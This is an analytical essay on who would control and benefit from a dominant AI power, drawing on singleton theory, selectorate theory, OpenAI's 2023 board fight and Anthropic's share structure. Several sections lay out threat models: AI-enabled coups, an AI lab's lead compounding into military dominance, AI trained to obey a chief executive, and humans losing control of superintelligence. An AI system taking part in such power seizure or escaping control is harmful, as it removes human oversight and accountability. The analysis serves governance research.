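# Who Would Control a Dominant AI Power, and Who Would Share Its Gains

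## What it means for one power to dominate, and what that leaves open

A world is unipolar when one power outweighs all the others, and multipolar when several powers can hold one another in check. These terms usually describe the balance between states, but writers on artificial intelligence use "unipolar" for a more extreme possibility, in which a company, a state or a group of states gains so much from advanced AI that no other actor or coalition can successfully resist it. Such an actor is a dominant power. Nobody knows whether AI will produce one. If it does, its dominance would still leave open who controls it and who receives the gains.

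Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ on how skilled those people are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. An AI system is aligned, in the narrow sense used here, if it reliably does what those directing it intend, whether they are a tyrant or a parliament.

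An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. Better systems find better algorithms, which make better systems, in a loop. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, and this must hold through many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain, progress starts to slow right away. Based on past efficiency gains in software, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

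### How a lead in AI could become dominance

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' published views into camps, one of which holds what they call the dominance doctrine, a forecast in three steps. First, AI takes over the work of AI research, so that even a small lead begins to widen on its own. The leader then turns its better AI into military and industrial strength, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Finally, the leader uses that strength, or threatens to use it, to shut down everyone else's AI programmes. The leader's position before this last step is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". A different camp in the same survey expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without giving anyone weapons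 that could defeat every rival.

There may also be a peaceful route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins with a simple growth model. Today economies grow roughly exponentially, so a country twice the size of its rival stays twice the size if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do the work, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Output then follows

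Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, k a constant and t the time elapsed. Put in two countries, one starting at twice the output of the other. When the larger is three quarters of the way to the date at which the formula sends its output to infinity, it leads by five to one. At nine tenths of the way it leads by eleven to one. Real economies do not go to infinity, but the gap could get very wide before the formula stopped applying.

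Two obstacles could keep a leading AI country from outgrowing the rest of the world. First, countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift it past half. The second obstacle, copying, looks more serious. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would lie outside the leading country. Its AI companies would earn a lot by selling abroad, and the technology would spread with the sales. The tentative conclusion is that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from leaking out.

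RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) runs simulations across a wide range of assumptions. In them, early leads either fade as rivals catch up or compound into extreme dominance, depending on whether feedback effects pass certain thresholds. A leader can pull away even without AI that improves itself, by learning from the data its customers generate and spending its profits on more infrastructure. The simulations identify the conditions for dominance but do not estimate how likely the real world is to meet them.

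All of these routes assume that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance camp disagrees on this point with those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. If the pessimists are right, the winner of the race will not control its AI, and who governs the winner will hardly matter. The discussion from here on assumes alignment, except where stated otherwise.

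### The argument

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the fully developed form of dominance a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

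Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing could thwart it. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else found it worthwhile to join, and if they could monitor and enforce compliance. A singleton need not be monolithic, since its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. All of these examples would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race. Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

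A dominant power can fall short of this. It might be able to defeat every outsider yet leave them to govern themselves, or it might be unstable at home.

1. To call an actor dominant is to describe its strength against outsiders: nobody else can successfully resist it. To call a world order a singleton is to add that the agency at the top can also defeat challengers from within.
2. Neither description identifies the people who make up that agency, or how they reach decisions. A republic that no general can overthrow and a dictatorship that no uprising can topple both qualify.
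3. What people living under such a power experience (their laws, their safety, their income, their means of removing a bad ruler) depends largely on who makes its decisions and on whose behalf.
4. So the news that one power will dominate does not settle how people would fare. For that, one has to know who decides and who benefits.

The second premise follows almost directly from Bostrom's list. The third is a claim about the world, so it needs support. The best support is the loss of outside checks when there is only one power. Bostrom notes that in a world of many states, a state with a ruinous economic system loses ground to its competitors, other states may intervene, some of its people emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, so internal arrangements would be the only protection left and would matter more than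 they do now.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as something that many parties hold at once, and so warns that AI could strengthen a government's control at the expense of its people's. On the narrower question of catastrophe, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI power nor spreading it widely is safe in itself. The outcome depends on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on institutional limits.

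Still, the third premise includes the word "largely" because dominance alone settles some things. People have no rival state to flee to or appeal to. Someone who cares above all about a small country's independence loses it under any world government, however well run.

The winner's nationality does not identify its controlling group, meaning the smallest set of people whose agreement is enough to direct the winner. The AI company Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is created will help determine whose security it protects and whose interests it serves, and that democratically elected governments should bear the responsibility. This agrees with the third premise, but it does not settle who would control a democratic winner. Amadori and colleagues warn that any group in control of a superintelligence, even in a democracy, would be powerful enough to ignore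 checks and balances. They raise the possibility of what others call an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters.

### Who controls and who benefits

Suppose the founder of an AI company and four colleagues direct the only superintelligence in the world and pay every adult on Earth a comfortable income. Control is then about as narrow as it can be, while the benefits are shared about as widely as they can be. Now suppose the same five people keep the money instead. If machines have taken over most work by then, income goes mostly to the owners of capital and land, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects in the absence of redistribution, and everyone else has little to live on and little to bargain with. The structure of control is the same in both cases, so who benefits depends on what those five people want.

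Wide control also leaves open who shares the gains. Suppose that 250 million voters in one country elect the legislature that directs the dominant power, and the legislature spends all the gains at home. The country is a prosperous democracy, but well over seven billion people outside it have neither a vote nor a share. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* concludes that, under some pessimistic assumptions about AI, countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose the leverage to compete in world markets and politics. A farmer in one of those countries would be better off, at least this year, under the five founders who pay than under the 250 million voters who don't. In the fourth case, an assembly of most of the world's countries directs the power and shares the gains with everybody, including people whose governments have no seat.

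The cases show that the people who control the power and the people who benefit from it can be different. But whoever is in control can change how the gains are shared, while people who only receive a share cannot change who is in control. The founders can therefore stop sharing whenever they want, and nobody can make them resume.

### Whether the number of powers and their control are really separate

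The number of powers and the identity of those in control can't vary quite independently, though the argument so far has treated them as if they could. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which the organisation describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, explains why. Whoever first builds AGI must decide what to align it to, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. Unless others check it in time, the project becomes a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it.

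How likely one power is to dominate depends on who builds the AI. Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely to dominate, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. A single government has no higher authority over it, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold components essential to chipmaking until it shared its AI. A consortium of governments would be even harder to stop, since it could command more force, include the entire chip supply chain, and leave fewer adversaries outside.

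This means that news about dominance is also news about control. Some invented numbers make the effect visible:

| Who builds AGI first | Chance of being first | Chance of then becoming dominant | Share of all cases of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| One government | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| A consortium of governments | 10% | 30% | 25% |

The company is the most likely to get there first, but it dominates in only one in four of the worlds where anybody does. The same point came up before the current race, in a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found that plausible, but added that any small group involved could hardly have done it.

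Dominance counts against rule by a company, but it may count in favour of rule by a small group inside a state. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country must block exports that its own companies want to make, and a democracy with competing interests may never manage that. Forethought names a coup as one way the exports could be blocked, since a small group with obedient AI running the government and the economy could forbid the sales. The net effect on how many people share control is unclear, and nobody has good estimates for either side.

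The fourth step holds only in a weaker form, in which dominance is evidence of who is in control but does not settle the question. A company could still be in control. Forethought rates one company outgrowing the world as less likely than one country doing so, but still "strikingly plausible". If a government seizes a company's AI, it remains open which officials would then command it.

Forethought's recommendations assume that dominance does not by itself determine who decides and who gains. It prefers that a government, not a company, run the first AGI project, because company rules were never meant for political power and the AI would probably answer to the chief executive or, failing that, to the largest shareholders. It also prefers several governments to one, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. It would give votes mainly to a coalition of democracies, but it wants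 other countries to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly so that they have less reason to steal the AI or attack the project.

The consortium that looks best as a safeguard against autocracy is, on the same reasoning, the builder most likely to become dominant. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for such a project but concedes that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. Someone choosing between the two has to weigh a higher chance of a single dominant power against a better chance that many people have a say in it.

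## How to find out who controls a dominant power

Suppose it becomes clear that a company, a government or a group of governments will be the dominant power. Thousands of people work in any of these, and most of them will have no say in what it does.

Formal control is the right to decide under law, charter or treaty, while effective control is the ability to have one's decisions carried out. The sociologist Max Weber meant something close to effective control by "power". *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws on Weber to define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". Most of the time the same people have both kinds of control, because most employees and officials obey whoever is entitled to give them orders. Any difference becomes visible when somebody refuses, so the best evidence about who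 controls an organisation usually comes from its disputes.

### What to check and what to ask

Begin with the things that make the power dominant. For an AI power there are about five:

- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy and enough computers to run it has the system.
- Computing capacity, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity. A supplier who can switch these off has a say even if it owns nothing else.
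- Training instructions, the written aims, examples and scoring rules that shape what the AI tries to do and whose orders it follows.
- Deployment, or who may use the AI, for what, and with which safeguards.
- Armed force, including police, soldiers and autonomous weapons. A company normally has none, so this line leads to its government.

For each of them, there are four questions to answer: who can give orders about it, who can refuse in a way that makes the order fail, who can remove the person giving the orders, and who can see what is really being done. The answers should be names, or at least job titles. It helps to answer each question twice, once from the rules and once from what happened the last time someone tried to use that power. People tend to skip the last question, but the other powers depend on knowing what is being done, since a director can't stop a training run she doesn't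 know about.

These answers show who belongs to the controlling group. It consists of the person who gives the orders, everyone whose refusal would stop the work and whom that person could not replace in time, and anyone who could dismiss that person and enforce the dismissal. Engineers who would resign in protest belong to the group if replacing them would take two years, but not if they could be replaced within the month.

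Different items on the list may identify different groups. If the generals don't answer to the people who run the data centres, both groups have to agree before the power can act as one, unless one can coerce the other. Soldiers can occupy a data centre, so the group that controls the armed forces can override the others.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went through an open fight in 2023 over who ran it, though it was not a dominant power at the time. A later lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made public many of the private messages about the fight. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial, but the messages themselves are hard to dispute.

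On paper, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent was the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). On 17 November 2023, four directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Toner later testified at the trial to a pattern of behaviour that included "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

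The dismissal began to fail the same evening, when Greg Brockman, the company's president, and its head of research resigned. On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested shares that people would leave behind. Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night, after the board had appointed its second interim chief executive in three days.

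By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that without these people OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was". Investors were looking into legal action. Sutskever signed the letter too, and testified in 2026 that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

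On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's leaders discussed the next board by text message. Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella wrote "No". Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote "Strong strong no" about another. Altman returned that night with a board made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. According to California Insider, Taylor, who became chairman, later testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. That is correct, but it leaves out Altman's discussions with Microsoft about who should join.

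| | On paper | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give orders? | The chief executive, under the board | The board named two interim chiefs, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave |
| Who could refuse? | Microsoft, on "Major Decisions" such as a merger | The staff, with Microsoft's job offers behind them |
| Who could remove the chief executive? | A majority of the board | The board did, for less than five days |
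| Who could see what was going on? | The board | Mainly the managers and staff |

Microsoft, an investor without a seat on OpenAI's board, was better informed about ChatGPT than directors who had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said in his defence that the board had been talking for months about building a chat product, but he conceded that he had probably sent no email about the release. In January 2023 he texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask when he would prefer the paid version to start.

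By this procedure, the controlling group that week was roughly Altman, the senior people who would follow him, and Microsoft's leadership. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. The staff could bring the company to a halt but couldn't appoint anyone. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing, and its offer to hire the staff made their threat to quit easier to carry out, since they would keep their pay and work with the same colleagues. The group still needed the old directors' signatures, so the directors could bargain. Altman came back without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his firing.

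This reading has weak points. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left, and the directors were prepared to find out. According to one Microsoft executive's email, a "whole horde" of employees was already promising to resign on Friday, before any public job offer, which suggests that Microsoft's part was smaller than it looks from the texts. Microsoft also didn't get everything it wanted. Its president called Summers "too risky", and Altman accepted him anyway. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about his earlier remark about OpenAI, that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology and about Microsoft's ability to carry on if OpenAI collapsed. Finally, the fight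 was about who should be chief executive, and the same people might not have prevailed, or even agreed, on what to train the next model to do.

### What happens when AI does the staff's work

The employees' threat to leave worked because the 23 who did not sign the letter probably could not have kept ChatGPT running and trained its successor. If the company's AI systems could do the research, maintain the service and plan the next training run, 23 people might be enough, and a threat by the other 747 to leave might carry little weight.

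*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that a leader with an AI workforce would not have to persuade people to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who needs that many helpers has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Stead and Hobbs expect that leaders would not have to persuade the people just below them either. Heads of state have relied on generals and senior officials, and heads of companies on boards and executives, all of whom could turn on them. Loyal AI could take over what these people do, which would also make an AI-enabled coup possible.

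If AI did the staff's work, whether a board became stronger would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. In 2023, the staff's leverage worked against OpenAI's board. If OpenAI's systems had done all the work and answered to the board, its dismissal of Altman would probably have held. If they had answered to Altman, the directors could have voted him out and changed nothing. Microsoft's position would also change. Its ability to hire the staff would matter little, but its data centres would matter more because the entire workforce would run on them. Control over training instructions and computing capacity would take over much of the importance that the staff once had.

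The change may not be smooth. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might replace entry-level office workers first, leaving organisations top-heavy. For a while, the few people doing work AI still can't do would be very hard to replace, and ten of them could stop a company that once took hundreds to stop. But ten people are also much easier to pay off, watch or bring into the inner circle, and they would lose their leverage once AI learned to do their jobs too.

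### Why the size of the group matters

Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly so that AGI would not be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents". By his account, when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. These worries are about a leader's character and succession. Political scientists have a different argument for control by large groups, which holds even if every leader is equally selfish.

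In selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*), the selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is something like a majority of voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. The group that controls a dominant power is roughly the leader plus the winning coalition.

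A leader has $1,000 to spend. She can divide it among her supporters or buy a public good, such as clean water or honest courts, that is worth $20 to each person in the country.

| Supporters needed (W) | Private reward for each | Public good, worth to each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 | The private reward |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | Either |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | The public good |

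The rows for 10 and 100 come from the original example, and the break-even at 50 follows from it. If the country has 1,000 people, the public good is worth $20,000 in total. A leader with ten supporters still hands them $1,000 instead, which makes sense for her because a rival could otherwise win them over with cash.

The size of the selectorate, S, also matters, because a supporter who defects to a rival has only a W/S chance of a place in the rival's coalition of W people. University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, works this out in a simplified model. Setting aside the public good, the rival can promise his whole budget R to W people, so each member of the selectorate expects R/S from him. The leader only has to beat that for each of her own W supporters, so keeping power costs her W × R/S. With a $1,000 budget, ten supporters and a selectorate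 of 100, she pays $100 and keeps $900. With a selectorate of 1,000, she pays $10. The best arrangement for the leader is therefore a large selectorate and a tiny coalition. A party with millions of members and a committee of ten at the top looks broad-based, but the large membership keeps the ten loyal, because a defector would have little chance of a place in a rival's coalition.

Enormous wealth from AI might change this, depending on how much supporters value extra money. In the lecture version, a supporter values the thousandth dollar as much as the first, so a leader with few supporters keeps paying them however rich she gets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume diminishing returns. Under that assumption, supporters who already have more than they can use start to care about clean air and safe streets, and the leader spends some of the money on things everybody shares. Public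 goods could then be fairly cheap relative to a large windfall, even when a small group rules. This gives only weak grounds for hope, because the supporters might prefer things that benefit only them, such as security against everyone else.

The statistical evidence for the theory is much weaker than its logic. *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book that made it famous, reported that coalition size predicted growth, literacy, health and civil liberties better than democracy did. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the regressions and found that the book's method for holding democracy constant was mathematically the same as leaving democracy out. Since coalition size and democracy are closely correlated (0.8), the estimated effects of coalition size had included effects of democracy. With democracy properly included, 33 of 70 results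 lost their statistical significance or changed sign. The book's estimate that people under the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest was more than four times too high.

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) has since defended the theory with a better measure of W, comparing it with eight standard measures of regime type across 30 kinds of government policy. The dispute is about whether coalition size explains anything beyond democracy as a whole. This may matter little to someone assessing an AI project, because both sides associate broad control with better public services and disagree about which feature of broad control explains the link.

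Another criticism does matter here. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, doubts that the selectorate and the coalition mean much without working institutions to govern how power changes hands. A newly dominant AI company would lack such institutions, so we would have to guess W from who could refuse and who could be replaced, as in the procedure above. If AI has replaced everyone the leader used to need, W is close to zero and the theory no longer predicts anything, because she has nobody to buy off and can spend everything as she likes, generously or not.

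### Variety, and what it costs

In selectorate theory, the members of the coalition are interchangeable. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how powerholders differ and what happens if a limited number of them decide how humanity uses its resources after an intelligence explosion. Based on three models, it estimates that the best number of powerholders, considering diversity alone, is between 10,000 and a million, provided that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

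The simplest reason the number of people in control matters is that some motivations are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is strongly motivated to do what is actually right with nearly all their resources, and another one in 10,000 is equally motivated to do something incompatible. Everybody else mostly wants resources close to home and will trade away the distant ones for little in return. The value of the future then depends on how the two rare types split the distant resources. With ten people in charge, there is almost certainly nobody of the first type, and the expected result is about 0.1% of what was possible. With 1,000 in charge it is about 9%, and with 10,000 about 43%. It levels off at 50%, since the two types are equally common. These figures depend on the assumed rates, and Forethought's own guesses for how common the first type is range from one person in four to one in a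 million.

The second model involves moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about little for something they care about more. Suppose each person mainly wants to fund their own project, but also values a dollar anyone spends on a shared good, such as preventing suffering, at a small fraction m of a dollar spent on that project. If N people agree to spend a dollar each on the shared good, each gives up $1 and gets N × m dollars' worth of value. The deal is worth making only when N is at least 1/m. If m is a thousandth, 100 people won't make the deal but 5,000 will. The arithmetic is the same as in the $1,000 budget example, with values in place of bribes.

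Sharing power among more people could also improve reflection. A single ruler would be surrounded by people and AI systems that depend on him and have little reason to tell him he is wrong. A few dozen independent powerholders could argue with one another. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come early, when power goes from one person to tens or hundreds, or from one like-minded group to several.

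Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* does not accept the argument that people would agree on the right values if they thought long enough, so it hardly matters who does the thinking. The argument draws support from the fact that nearly everybody already wants health, wealth and freedom.

The weakest assumption in all three models is that the controlling group's members are selected at random. A small group that seizes power will probably be colleagues or political allies, and fifty people who have worked together for ten years may have only two or three distinct outlooks among them. So once the controlling group is known, its size matters, but so do its members' backgrounds and whether any of them would disagree with the others in a meeting.

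A very large number of powerholders could also be worse, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone willing to cause a catastrophe or threaten one. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is willing to, and at those rates adding powerholders stops helping at around 10,000. But that assumes one person could do the damage before the others noticed, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Overall, its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the range in the models.

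The more ordinary problem with variety among those in charge is deadlock. If ten parties must all consent, and each would approve a reasonable proposal 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all ten approve about 60% of the time. With fifty parties, it is about 8%. The same proposal would almost always pass a majority vote among those fifty. Vetoes cause the deadlock, so a power can put many people in charge and still avoid it, as long as few of them can block proposals alone.

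Veto holders can also get money for their approval. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed Microsoft's approval under a 2019 agreement, and a large financing round depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft gave up some rights over OpenAI's cloud business and ended up with 27% of the company and a promise of $250 billion in purchases. If every member of an international body has a veto, we should expect members to bargain with it in the same way.

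Slow decision-making is harder to judge. Microsoft could set up a subsidiary in a weekend because a handful of people could commit $25 billion. A parliament could not have acted that fast. Slowness may be a serious handicap for a power still racing its rivals. But once a power dominates and nobody is catching up, taking a year over a decision that will last for centuries seems worthwhile, except in an emergency. A group that can't decide at all usually leaves the decisions to whoever runs things from day to day.

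### Two common mistakes

Finding out who controls a company takes more than reading its charter and contracts, but they still matter. On paper, four people controlled OpenAI in November 2023, and they lost that control within days. Yet the old directors had to appoint the new ones, and a contract clause gave Microsoft its say in 2025. Legal rights matter most when the people who have to carry out an order are unsure whose side to take, because many of them will side with whoever is legally entitled to give it.

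The other mistake is to judge how widely control is shared by counting a body's members when one of them sets the agenda. Suppose a council of nine is choosing between plans A, B and C by voting on two at a time, with the winner facing the remaining plan. Three members rank them A, B, C, another three B, C, A, and the last three C, A, B. If everyone votes according to their ranking, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to three. The member who sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result, even though each member has one vote. To get A, that member puts B against C first, B wins, and then A beats B. To get C, they start with A against B, A wins, and then C beats A.

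AI would give an agenda-setter far more ways to influence decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a US government council that oversees all American AI development, in which a leading company holds only three of the nine seats but supplies the council's AI. In time, the company's systems draft most of the proposals, its models evaluate the options, and its security rules determine what the other members see. When the president tries to block a merger that the company wants, economic models produced for the council forecast disaster, and the idea is dropped without opposition. This scenario is fictional, but something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI's old board appointed successors from a list that Altman had been clearing with Microsoft by text message. An investigator can detect this kind of control by finding out who writes the first draft, who decides which options never reach a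 vote, and whether the members have any source of advice that the drafter doesn't supply.

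## Control by the leaders of a company

For the last couple of years, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in AI development, and ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are more or less interchangeable. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that even a lead that small could make one of these companies dominant, because a few months would matter far more during an intelligence explosion than they do now.

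### How months turn into dominance

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At the present pace of progress, the follower stays three months of work behind. Then each company reaches the point where its AI does research as well as its human staff, and its pace starts doubling every month, to twice the old pace in the first month, four times in the second and eight times in the third. When the follower reaches that point, the leader is already 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 months of old-pace progress past it. Three months later, the gap is 112 months of old-pace progress, or more than nine years.

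These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how long the acceleration lasts. If each company's pace levels off at eight times its old pace, the gap stops growing once it reaches two years. Rivals and governments have a much better chance against a company two years ahead than against one that is nine years ahead and still pulling away.

Cotra describes two ways a company could use such a lead. In the first, it sells its AI to everyone, including the state. Once only AI can patch software fast enough, catch AI-run fraud or stop intelligent drones, the police and the army have to rely on the best AI, which only this company makes. If the company has trained that AI to follow the chief executive, the government is in effect staffed by the chief executive's agents. In the second, the company sells nothing and uses its AI to develop advanced weapons.

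Forethought argues that the main obstacle is the government of the company's home country, which can anticipate much of this because AI companies are fairly open about the plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's investor prospectus to mean that its core business is making AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

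The US government could intervene in an AI company without new laws. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the controls it already has over defence contractors. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company disclose what its technology can do and put government orders first. Officials grant or refuse security clearances, limit what foreigners may learn, block foreign investors and work inside contractors' plants. Contractors have protected their independence by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories over many electoral districts. Bostrom expects AI companies to find it harder to protect theirs, since they may become enormously rich while employing few people, and voters may blame them for lost jobs.

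All these powers have to be used in time. Drafting a regulation takes months, and in the example above the gap grew from 14 months to nine years in three months. A government whose own cyber-defence ran on the company's AI would also have to use that AI to investigate the company. These powers are therefore a strong obstacle early on and a weak one later, and a lot depends on whether anyone outside the company can see its internal models, not just the ones it sells.

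### Who can remove whom

If the government doesn't step in, only people who can dismiss a company's chief executive or block his decisions could stop him.

At OpenAI, these people sit on the board of a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial side into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation owns 26% of this corporation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or a stand-in decides whether to release a model.

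Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. If a simple majority decides, at least four of the nine shared directors would have to vote against a board they belong to before the Foundation could dismiss it. The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. With $167 billion, it is now the largest charity in the country, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with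 so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School objects instead that nobody could restrain the Foundation's directors if they did use their power. He and Idan Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the brand would not renew its Israeli licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Fried thinks the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also damaged their own cause, because he has outlasted them at OpenAI. But only three companies have tried guardians of this sort, so there is little evidence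 that they usually backfire.

Anthropic splits control between two special shares, neither of which pays any money, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body whose members have no financial interest in the company, holds the single Class T share, which elects and removes four of the seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

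The founders have a far larger share of the votes than of the company. Together they own roughly a tenth of it, based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If no majority of them agrees on how to use the F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders were left, two of them could therefore cast 50.1% of the votes.

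The trust is weaker than its four board seats suggest. Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June. In late October, one of the other trustees ran a health charity, another ran a national security think tank and the third taught physics at Harvard. According to the prospectus, trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they act mainly through the directors they pick. They may also leave that power unused. The forum writer loops (2026) noted in early October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that one of the trust's board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive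 breaking ties.

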